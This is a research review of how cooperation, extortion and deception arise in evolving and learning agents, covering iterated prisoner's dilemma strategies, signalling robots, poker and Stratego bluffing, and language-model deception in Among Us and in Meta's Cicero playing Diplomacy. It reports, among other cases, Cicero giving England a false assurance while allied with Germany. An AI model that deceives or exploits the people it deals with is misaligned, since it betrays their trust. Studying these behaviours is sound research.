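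If an agent plays two rounds before it updates its policy, learning favours cooperation on average when

b × Var(y) > 2c

The agent can lose c by cooperating in both rounds, but only cooperation in the first can get it a better partner. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the values in the simulations, the variance in how often agents cooperate has to exceed about 0.07. It is zero if every agent cooperates half the time, and 0.25 if half the agents always cooperate and the rest never do. With c = 1, no amount of variation is enough in two rounds, although longer episodes make the condition easier to meet.

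Partner choice therefore has no effect when all agents behave alike, which may also be why assortative matchmaking failed without reward networks. Differences between agents can arise by chance. In simulations with 1,000 agents that all began by cooperating half the time, a higher learning rate made their behavior vary enough for a group of cooperators to form. Defectors remained, however, and the populations tended to split into a cooperative cluster and a defecting one.

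Keeping only pairs of defectors together works just as well over two rounds, because a defector then risks being stuck with another defector. The model's agents learn to defect when partners always stay together or always separate. They can't respond to a partner's last move, so even a permanent partner can't punish defection.

Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues also combined partner choice with copying in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*. Evolving players chose and refused partners according to the payoffs they expected. Most populations became almost fully cooperative. But when players tolerated few defections, or when the penalty for being alone was small, some populations ended up with everyone refusing to play, which eliminated both exploitation and the gains from cooperation.

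### What a group's total can hide

A high total return does not show that a group is free of exploitation. McKee and colleagues assigned each of their agents a fixed target for how rewards should be divided, expressed as an angle. At 0°, an agent wants all the reward to go to itself, at 45° it wants an equal division, and at 90° it wants everything to go to the others. Its reward for learning was

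r − w × |target angle − actual angle|

where r is the agent's own reward and w sets the strength of the preference. The researchers trained uniform populations, in which every agent had the same target, and mixed ones, in which targets varied around an average. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one gets everything.

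| Population | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6 | 0.38 | 764 | 0.95 |
| All 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Among the pure altruists, most agents worked for the others while a few collected most of the apples, even though no agent had a selfish preference. In HarvestPatch, this population had the highest total return, so selecting populations by total return would have favored it over the more equal mixed population.

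McKee and colleagues argue that mixed preferences help agents avoid this kind of specialisation. The comparison is not quite fair, because there was no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where the mixed and uniform populations had the same average, mixing preferences made little difference to the total in Cleanup. The 75° populations may have succeeded as much because of their average preference as because of their variety.

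These preferences were fixed, so the experiment does not show which of them selection would favour. But in two of the mixed populations that did well, agents with higher targets cleaned more pollution in Cleanup, left more of the last apples in a patch in HarvestPatch, and tended to earn less relative to their groupmates. So ranking agents within their groups would probably have favoured the more selfish agents.

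As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Wang and colleagues' experiment, and recent work takes up only parts of it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) builds altruism and fairness into its agents' preferences. In Harvest, these agents kept collecting apples at a steady rate, while the returns of agents trained by two other methods declined during the game.

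*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) drops Wang and colleagues' assumption that agents can see one another's rewards. It also compares choosing the training settings by the group's total return with choosing them by Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' returns and is therefore low if any agent gets very little. With three, five or seven agents, the settings that gave the highest total return scored near the bottom on Nash welfare.

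*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) is closer to the shared reward networks, because it selects whole groups of simulated creatures that share the basis of their control systems. Group fitness depends partly on the total resources its members gain and lose. Exchanges between members cancel out of this total, because one creature's gain is another's loss. Selection on the total therefore does nothing to stop one member from taking resources from another, although it can act against free-riding in Cleanup, which lowers the group's total.

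## When does extortion succeed in an evolving population?

An agent that always defects gets nothing once its partner stops cooperating. Over many rounds with the same partner, an agent can exploit that partner for longer by cooperating just often enough that the partner still benefits from cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a simple strategy, which they called extortion, can guarantee its user a fixed, larger share of whatever the two players gain.

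### How an extortioner fixes the split

Suppose two players repeat the donation game indefinitely, with b = 3 and c = 1, and one of them cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share y of the rounds, this player cooperates in a share 0.6y. Their average payoffs per round are

extortioner: 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y

partner: 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y

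The extortioner scores three times as much as its partner, whatever the partner does. Against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 2.4 and the partner gets 0.8, whereas two cooperators would get 2 each.

The ratio of 3 is the extortion factor, χ. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives the probability of returning cooperation for any χ as (b + χc)/(c + χb). When χ = 1, the probability is 1 and the strategy is tit-for-tat. As χ grows, the probability falls towards c/b, where the partner would gain nothing by cooperating.

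Extortion strategies belong to a larger family, the zero-determinant strategies, which enforce a relation of the form

α × own payoff + β × partner's payoff + γ = 0

between the two players' average payoffs. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, hence the name, but Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund have a simpler proof. Count the player's last move as a probability of 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, and look at how its probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next.

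| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff | Change in the extortioner's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 1 to 0.6, or −0.4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 3 | 1 to 0, or −1 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 3 | −1 | 0 to 0.6, or +0.6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | None |

In every row, the change equals 0.1 times the extortioner's payoff minus 0.3 times the partner's. Over a long game, the expected changes add up to the difference between the final probability and the initial one, which can't be more than 1. The average change per round therefore goes to zero, so the extortioner's average payoff approaches three times its partner's. This holds however the partner plays, even if the partner has a longer memory.

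The partner gains by giving in. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 point and gets back 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, so an agent that tries only to raise its own score will learn to cooperate every time. Press and Dyson simulated an adapting player against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5, using the standard payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. In all ten runs they plot, the adapting player ended up with about 1.59 a round and the extortioner with 3.94.

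A partner that understands the extortion could refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms, which hurts both players. But this only works if the extortioner can change its strategy in response. Press and Dyson advise an extortioner to keep its strategy unchanged against an opponent that adapts without understanding the extortion.

### Beating every partner and earning less

In the worked example, an extortioner never earns less than the player it meets:

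| Payoff to | Against an extortioner | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.8 | 2 | −1 |
| Unconditional defector | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each cooperates 60% as often as the other, which is possible in the long run only if neither cooperates, so both earn zero. In a large population of extortioners, a rare cooperator loses every match 2.4 to 0.8 but still earns more on average than the extortioners, who mostly play each other. If copying depends on average payoff, cooperators spread until extortioners make up a third of the population. Both types then earn 1.6, and a defector can invade because it would earn 2.

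*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) reports the same problem for a zero-determinant strategy that holds every partner's score at 2 under the standard payoffs. Its opponent was win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. The zero-determinant player wins this match 2.455 to 2, but two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two zero-determinant players earn 2 each. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore earns more in any mixture of the two, and it eliminated the zero-determinant strategy even when starting with only 10% of the population. Simulations with 1,024 agents gave the same result.

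The exception Adami and Hintze found was a strategy that recognises its own kind by a tag, cooperates with it and uses the zero-determinant strategy on everyone else. Such players can take over from unconditional defectors if they start with more than 20% of the population. The two researchers expect the advantage to be short-lived, since opponents can evolve countermeasures such as imitating the tag. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues tested 164 strategies in pairs, using a copying process. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their total payoff. The strategies that best resisted invasion also recognised one another, using a pattern of moves called a "handshake".

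### Why population size matters

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund introduced ten million random strategies, each based on the last round, into an evolving population and measured how much time it spent near extortion. With b = 3 and c = 1, extortion was more common than expected by chance only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, strategies like win-stay, lose-shift took over and average payoffs rose.

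Extortion does better in small populations partly because extortioners have fewer chances to meet each other. Suppose one of M players is an unconditional cooperator and the rest are extortioners with an extortion factor of 3. The cooperator earns 0.8 in every match. Each extortioner earns 2.4 against the cooperator and 0 against each of the other M − 2 extortioners. With three players, the extortioners average 1.2 per match and are ahead. With four, everyone averages 0.8, and in any larger population the cooperator is ahead.

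In general, a lone cooperator overtakes extortioners when the population size M is greater than 1 + χ. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund find that win-stay, lose-shift also always outscores extortioners above this size. Extortioners must therefore be greedier to succeed in a bigger population. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) likewise finds that extortion is stable in a finite population only if it is demanding enough. In small populations, agents are also at a disadvantage if they help their rivals, as in the one-shot donation game.

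In large populations, extortion can still help cooperation get started. An extortioner among defectors earns 0, just as they do, so extortioners can become common by chance. A lone cooperator loses 1 to each defector but gains 0.8 from each extortioner, so it does better than its neighbours once more than about 56% of them are extortioners. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen excluded extortion strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size they tried.

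The results above are for two-player games. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) finds that when many players take part in each game, extortioners can take over a population of any size. A large population may therefore offer less protection against extortion in games like Cleanup, where five agents play at once.

### Generous strategies and networks

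Zero-determinant strategies can also be generous. For example, a generous player might always return cooperation and cooperate after a defection with probability 0.2. Two such players settle into cooperation and earn 2 each. Against an unconditional defector, the generous player earns −0.2 and the defector earns 0.6. The generous player loses the match, but the defector earns far less than it would by cooperating.

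Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how generous a successful strategy can be. Compared with mutual cooperation, the player above loses 2.2 against the defector, while the defector loses 1.4, or 0.64 for each point the generous player loses. In a population of N players under weak selection, no other strategy has an advantage over a generous one if this ratio is at least

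(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

For N = 100 that is about 0.51, which here means forgiving at most 28% of defections. In simulations that allowed any strategy based on the last round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these strategies as expected by chance. Extortioners were abundant and generous players nearly absent only in very small populations.

On networks, whether extortion survives depends on how agents change their strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, placed cooperators, defectors and extortioners on a square lattice and on a network with a few highly connected members. When agents imitated more successful neighbours, extortioners died out under all conditions that allowed cooperators to survive. Under other conditions, defectors usually took over.

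Extortion persisted when each agent instead considered a random alternative strategy and switched if that strategy would earn more against its current neighbours. Extortioners also helped cooperators survive: with b − c fixed at 1, cooperators competing only with defectors vanished once b reached 1.09, but with extortioners present they survived up to b = 2. Small groups of extortioners formed by chance among the defectors, and a cooperator next to them could earn a positive payoff.

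The copying step in population-based training is closer to imitation, while learning from one's own rewards is closer to trying alternatives. If the comparison holds, learning could sustain extortion in a population where copying alone would eliminate it.

### Populations that evolve at different speeds

Extortioners do much better when their partners come from a separate population, because they never play their own kind. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 80 hosts, each playing the repeated donation game with the 25 symbionts living inside it. Hosts competed with hosts and symbionts with symbionts, and those with higher payoffs reproduced more. All of them cooperated at the start.

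When both populations evolved at a similar pace, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they gained at first by defecting against hosts that had hardly changed. But in the long run the hosts adopted extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts earned more than the 2 per round they would have received from mutual cooperation, while the symbionts earned close to nothing. These figures come from a single run that the researchers present as typical, so the exact share matters less than the fact that the hosts came out ahead.

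The slowly evolving side wins because its strategies last long enough for the fast side to adapt to them. Symbionts soon evolve to defect against a host that always defects, so it earns 0, but they soon evolve to cooperate with a host that extorts with a factor of 3, so it earns 2.4. That host could earn 3 for a while by defecting against the cooperative symbionts, but it evolves too slowly to switch in time.

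Different learning speeds within a single population can have the opposite effect. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 agents that all played one another. Instead of copying others, each agent adjusted its own strategy in small steps to raise its average payoff. The agents all ended up defecting when they learned at the same rate, but the population reached a generous form of tit-for-tat when the fastest could learn up to 39 times as quickly as the slowest.

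In both cases, the agents first stopped forgiving defections, but some slow learners still returned cooperation after forgiveness had disappeared. Cooperating raises an agent's payoff when it increases the partner's probability of cooperating in return by more than c/b, and enough such partners remained to lead the others back to cooperation. The outcome also depended on the benefit-to-cost ratio and was less predictable in populations of ten.

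### Possible lessons for leagues

None of these models describes a league, so applying their results to leagues is an inference. The results are relevant only if agents play repeated games and can respond to a partner's past moves.

A population of ten or fewer might be small enough for extortion to persist. Extortion might also persist in a large population divided into small groups, if agents play and copy only within their groups. Jaderberg and colleagues advise against using PBT with ten or fewer members because the results are unreliable.

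Extortion's success also depends on whether the program scores agents by total payoff or by margin over each partner. Under margin scoring, an extortioner gets +1.6 against a cooperator and a defector gets +4, while two cooperators get 0 each. Every act of cooperation lowers an agent's margin by b + c, so margin scoring in effect makes the donation game zero-sum. Counting wins or ranking players within each match creates a similar problem, because an extortioner never finishes behind its partner. Ranking a large population by average payoff avoids this problem.

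Matches won and average payoff can rank agents very differently. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to serve as an agent's learning rule, which decides how the agent changes its policy after each match. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, their agent lost to six of its eight opponents but had the highest average payoff. They point out that beating an opponent 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than cooperating for 3 each. A program that chose which agents to copy by matches won would therefore have passed over the agent with the highest payoff.

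Frozen opponents are an extreme case of slow evolution. An agent that trains against a frozen extortioner can raise its score only by cooperating more, so it learns to accept the unequal split. This makes the learner easier to exploit, but extortion would spread only if the program also copied or revived frozen agents according to their scores against the current learners, which AlphaStar's league did not do.

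PBT often copies learning rates along with weights. If slow learners score higher by making others adapt to them, copying could favour slow learning. But if copying makes learning rates more alike, it could also remove the variation that led to cooperation in Wolfe and Plotkin's model.

### Learning to extort, then to cooperate

Agents can discover extortion through training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how agents trained to influence their opponents' learning rediscovered strategies known from game theory. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could observe a partner learning over many games. These agents extorted naive learners, which adjust to raise their own rewards without accounting for other agents' learning. When two of the extorting agents played each other, their attempts to influence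 each other led both to cooperate.

This method needed two kinds of agent, one that learned quickly and one that learned slowly. In February 2026, researchers at Google reported that a single kind can play both roles (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). Their agents were small neural networks with a memory of the current game, so they could adapt to a partner during play while their weights stayed fixed, which the researchers call in-context learning. Between games, reinforcement learning changed the weights more slowly.

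Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with donation-game payoffs (b = 2, c = 1), so each player received 1 per round when both cooperated. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

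Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers ran the experiment with ten random seeds for each of two learning algorithms, the standard A2C and the new PPI, which predicts how a game will continue before choosing a move. In two control experiments, the agents ended in mutual defection. In one, they trained only against another learning agent. In the other, they were told at the start what partner they faced, so they did not have to work it out during the game.

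Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each strategy within a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. The PPI agent earned slightly less than mutual cooperation would have paid, but still took the larger share.
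3. They trained two of the extorting agents against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

These extortioners ended up cooperating because they were still adapting, whereas fixed extortioners hold each other to zero. In the earlier example, a player gives up 1 each time it cooperates with an extortioner and gets back 1.8. So if both players are extortioners and both can learn, each gains by cooperating more.

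The result is less stable with A2C, where some of the five runs in the third step reached cooperation and later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large language models, which also learn in context, but they tested it only on small networks in this one game.

The experiment involved no copying, so the agents became cooperative through learning and the choice of opponents. Selection could have worked against this, because the extortioner earned more than its partner in the second step. A program that copied the higher earner of the two would have replaced the adaptive agent with the one exploiting it.

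Learners that cooperated with each other still defected against some other opponents. During mixed training, agents that recognised a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat mostly defected against it. Lee and colleagues' learning rule led to similar behaviour. By the end of training against a naive learner, their agent cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. But two agents using the rule cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds overall. The researchers had encouraged this cooperation by crediting both copies with their average payoff when the rule trained against itself.

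Unlike Press and Dyson's extortioner, this agent had to keep changing its play to make its partner cooperate. When the researchers fixed its policy at the one it had reached by the end of the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. A league that stored a frozen copy of such an agent's last policy would lose the changes in play that had made its partner cooperate.

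## Under what conditions does deception evolve?

Deception works only while others respond to false signals, so its success also depends on how the receivers of those signals change. Extortion can succeed even when done openly, because the extortioner's partner often does best by giving in.

### Deception without intention

Some philosophers define deception by its function. They call a signal deceptive if it benefits the sender by misleading the receiver, and that benefit is why the sender keeps using it. The sender need not intend or understand anything. A false signal can spread because the agents that send it leave more copies of themselves, or because a learning agent gets more reward for sending it. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* treats reward as whatever makes a behaviour more frequent. It requires that the sender benefit, which excludes signals that mislead only by accident.

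One way to test for deception is to ask what would happen if receivers ignored the signal. For example, an agent that falsely promises to cooperate in the donation game gains nothing if its partner ignores the promise and defects.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) define a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause misinformation, even if the deceiver doesn't benefit directly. Krstić prefers their account to definitions based on signals, because an agent can deceive without sending any signal. Martínez objects in *Deception as cooperation* that functional theories can also count perfectly cooperative behaviour as deception. For example, two animals might both do best with a single alarm call for hawks and harmless shadows. The call would sometimes mislead the receiver, but deception is exploitative only if the receiver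 loses by it.

### Robots with lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) let simulated robots evolve their own signals. Ten robots at a time searched a three-metre-square arena for food. The food and a source of poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

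Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light had no penalty, but attracting others to the food put a robot at a disadvantage, because only eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away.

A neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot and did not change during the robot's life. In every generation, the program tested 100 colonies of ten robots and bred the next generation from 200 of the 1,000 robots, with random mutations. As in the token-pushing experiments by Waibel and colleagues, colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the program selected either the best individuals or every robot in the best colonies. The researchers evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each of these four combinations. For comparison, they repeated the experiments with the blue lights disabled.

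| Colony | Copying by | Signals that evolved | Colonies with lights did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony score | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Clones | Individual score | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated robots | Colony score | Near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated robots | Individual score | Mostly away from the food | Worse |

*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) compares robots that could signal with robots that could not in four cases. The ability to signal improved performance by 7% to 17% in three cases and reduced it by 4.7% in the fourth, in which unrelated robots competed as individuals to be copied. Unrelated robots misled one another only in that fourth case.

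Among clones selected by colony, 12 of the 20 populations signalled near the food and approached blue light. The other eight signalled near the poison, and seven of them avoided the light. Populations that signalled food scored higher on average (260 against 197), but no population switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have destroyed the communication.

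The unrelated, individually selected robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this response evolved early, while robots were still flashing at random. As more robots gathered at the food, the light became brightest there, so following it helped robots find food. A robot could then draw competitors away from the food by lighting up somewhere else. The researchers call this strategy deceptive. If they are right about how it began, it exploited a response that had evolved because the light was an unintended but reliable sign of food.

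### Hiding the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, the same team (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) later traced how these signals changed over time. They first forced unrelated robots to flash at random, and the robots evolved to approach the light within about ten generations. This supports the suggestion that crowding around the food made the light informative.

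When the robots' use of the light could evolve, the information it gave about the food peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply. By generation 52, robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison, but they never concealed the food completely. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so lighting up at the food attracted fewer competitors. Selection against this behavior therefore weakened, and mutations kept reintroducing it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

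Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 onward reduced signalling at the food by a third. But the robots had become better at finding the food and more of them gathered there, so the light became no less informative.

Mitri describes this behaviour as suppressing information, which she distinguishes from deception. She calls a signal deceptive if it leaves its receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it, and unreliable if it leaves them worse off than a random signal would. A robot that turns off its light at the food may only be withholding information, whereas one that lights up elsewhere to draw others away is deceiving them. The experiment does not show how much of the robots' advantage came from each behaviour.

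A later experiment offers some evidence of deception. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, compared populations that could see the blue light with populations that were blind to it. Among unrelated robots, the blind populations performed better. However, the populations evolved separately, so the result does not show that a single robot would have gained by ignoring the light. In the 2009 experiment, robots were still slightly attracted to the light after 500 generations, which suggests that following it remained useful.

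The 2010 experiment also varied relatedness in five steps, from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each. The researchers recorded how often the food lay in the quarter of a robot's view with the most blue light, the second most, and so on. From these four shares, they calculated

reliability = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the shares and H_max is its value when all four are equal. If the food is in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, reliability is about 0.32.

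Reliability and performance both rose with relatedness, although clones did no better than groups with a relatedness of 0.75. Performance did not rise significantly with relatedness in the blind populations, so the signals probably explain the improvement. The robots' signalling frequency was a poor guide to honesty and did not correlate significantly with relatedness when emitting light carried no penalty. Counting messages could therefore miss deception in a training population, so an engineer looking for it would need to compare signals with the facts and with what receivers do.

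### Why deception limits itself

Receivers can stop responding to a signal that is often false, but deception can still be very common where ignoring a true signal is dangerous. Mitri mentions great tits that give false alarm calls to scare other birds away from food. Suppose a bird loses 1 unit of food by fleeing from a false alarm and 9 on average by ignoring a real one. If a share d of alarms are false, a bird that always flees loses d per alarm and one that never flees loses 9(1 − d), so fleeing is better until 90% of alarms are false. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the birds should stop responding at 50%.

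A signal that is always false doesn't work either, because receivers can learn to do the opposite. The reliability measure reflects this, since it would equal 1 if the food were always in the darkest quarter of a robot's view.

Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, argue that total deception would leave receivers no reason to listen and senders no reason to signal. They simulated 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. Each agent saw which caste its opponent claimed, then fought or fled. A loser that had lied about its caste forfeited more than an honest loser. Against a winner from the middle caste, for example, it lost 75% of its resources instead of 50%. When an agent ran out of resources, its replacement copied the signalling strategy of the richer of two random members of its caste.

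At the start, 85% of the agents lied. After two million rounds under the harshest settings, almost none did. When the researchers halved all the settings, lying disappeared from the middle caste, but about a third of the top caste still lied. At a tenth of the original settings, lying in the top caste did not decline. This last result is weak evidence that deception is stable, because an average of only one member of that caste died per run, which gave selection almost no chance to act. The milder settings also changed the agents' starting resources and how much they lost by fleeing, so punishment may not explain all the differences.

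Honest and dishonest signals can also coexist without extra punishment for lying. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, studies a game in which two animals, each weak or strong, compete for a prize. Each animal first chooses whether to threaten, which does it no harm in itself, and then whether to fight. Honest animals threaten only if they are strong. A weak animal that bluffs by threatening scares off honest weak opponents but provokes attacks from strong ones.

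Suppose half the animals are strong and the prize is worth 4. When two weak animals fight, each loses 2, and a bluffer loses 3 when a strong animal attacks it. An honest weak animal gives way to every threat and breaks even on average against other honest weak animals, so it earns 0. If two bluffers meet, each backs down and gets the prize half the time.

| Share of weak animals that bluff | Bluffer's average payoff | Honest weak animal's average payoff |
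|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half | 0 | 0 |
| Almost all | −0.5 | 0 |

Bluffing benefits weak animals while it is rare, because there are many honest weak animals to scare. The benefit disappears when more than half of the weak animals bluff. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

Számadó's simulations produced both honest populations and lasting mixtures of honesty and bluffing, but the outcome depended heavily on the starting population. Populations that began with a random selection from 36 strategies mostly ended without meaningful signals, while those that began with eight selected strategies kept signalling much more often. Helgesen and colleagues had earlier found no stable mixture of honesty and cheating, but Számadó shows that this result depended on a combination of their assumptions, including random starting populations and a narrow range of prizes and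 costs. He thinks signals usually develop from cues that already carry some information, as the robots' light did.

Learning can also eliminate signals. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents on the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one player may be thirsty and the other decides whether to give it water. The first can signal thirst, but doing so lowers its own chance of survival. Each agent's reward was its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness. In all three cases the researchers tested, the most common result was that the first player never signalled, though in one case this happened in only 46% of runs. The other player learned mostly to give or mostly to keep the water, depending on the payoffs.

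But in each of these runs, the first player was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so signals could not carry any information about its thirst. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether honest signals can survive when needs vary, and even weaker evidence about lying.

### Bluffing in poker and Stratego

In zero-sum games with hidden information, the best strategy often includes some deception. Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot and one poker player knows whether its hand will win. The hand wins half the time. The player can bet 2 more chips, and its opponent must then fold or match the bet. If the player has a losing hand and doesn't bet, it gets nothing.

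| Bets with losing hands | Opponent's best response | Player's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold to every bet | 1 |
| Half the time | Folding and calling are equally good | 1.5 |
| Always | Call every bet | 1 |

A player wins the most when a third of its bets are bluffs. It wins less if it never bluffs, because opponents fold when it bets, or if it always bluffs, because they call. As in the game of threats, deception works best when it is limited.

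Agents can learn to bluff without copying one another. Heinrich and Silver's agents, which approached an equilibrium in Leduc hold'em, learned from their own results in self-play. In every equilibrium of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the second player bets with the lowest card a third of the time after the first player declines to bet. Any method that gets close to an equilibrium in that game will therefore produce bluffing, whether or not it uses a league.

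Stratego is a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained by self-play without a population of competing agents. DeepNash won 84% of its online games against expert human players. In one game, it chased a strong piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its highest-ranking piece. Such a move meets the functional definition of deception, but it is also good play, and both players accepted the possibility of bluffing when they started the game.

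### Language models in Among Us

Players can also deceive one another in words. In Among Us, most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a map, while a few secret impostors kill them. The players hold meetings to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all controlled by the language model Llama 3.2.

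Another language model, Gemini, sorted the statements it judged deceptive. It classed 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language. For example, an impostor might say it had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened. Gemini classed another 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment, and couldn't classify the rest. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no type of deception predicted who won.

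Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a defensive habit that may arise because safety training discourages plain falsehoods more than vagueness, but they did not test that explanation. Games with more ejections also have more meetings, so there may have been more talk of every kind. Vagueness is also not always deceptive, since an innocent crewmate may be unsure what happened.

Outright lies were so rare that the study could hardly measure whether lying helps an agent. The agents also did not learn between games, and no program copied the winners. The results therefore show how one trained model behaves when it has a reason to deceive, but not whether repeated competition would make it better at lying.

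### Cicero and the designer's intent

Diplomacy is a board game about alliances in pre-1914 Europe. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and the rules let them break any promise. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an agent that combined a planning program with a language model (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*). In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

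Meta's researchers said they had designed Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. The planner chose moves for Cicero and its partner, and the language model wrote messages to match. A promise could therefore be sincere, in that it matched the current plan, and still prove false if the plan later changed. The system also filtered out some messages that would have harmed its position by revealing too much to an opponent, so it could mislead by omission, like the robots that turned off their lights at the food.

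In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute the description of Cicero as honest. They report a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an attack through the North Sea, then assured England that it would help defend that area. Cicero then told Germany that England believed the assurance. A change of plan can't easily explain the assurance, because Cicero had already made the agreement with Germany.

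Neither account establishes how often Cicero deceived people. A few striking conversations can disprove the claim that it never lied, but not the claim that it was mostly honest. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and humans. They concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was still limited at deception and persuasion. If so, its deceptions may have contributed little to its success.

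Cicero's false assurance broke no rule of Diplomacy, but it conflicted with its designers' stated aim. A poker program that bluffs follows the rules and does what its designer intended. Bids are meant to find someone who can do the work, so a bidding agent that wins contracts by overstating its abilities defeats their purpose. Copying agents according to their scores could favour any of these behaviours that raises the score.

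## Does selection among language-model agents favour exploitation?

Copying a language-model agent can take very little compute. Much of a model's behaviour depends on its prompt, the instructions it is given before a task, so a program can copy an agent by giving its prompt to another instance of the same model. Researchers have used this to run experiments in which some prompts, strategies or sets of weights spread and displace others.

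### Generosity over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, a donor game with 12 agents that each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program paired the agents at random, and the donor in each pair could give any share of its units to the recipient, who received twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles. They would finish with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gave everything.

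No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not repay its donor. But donors saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn, how much that partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. So they could refuse to help agents that had been stingy.

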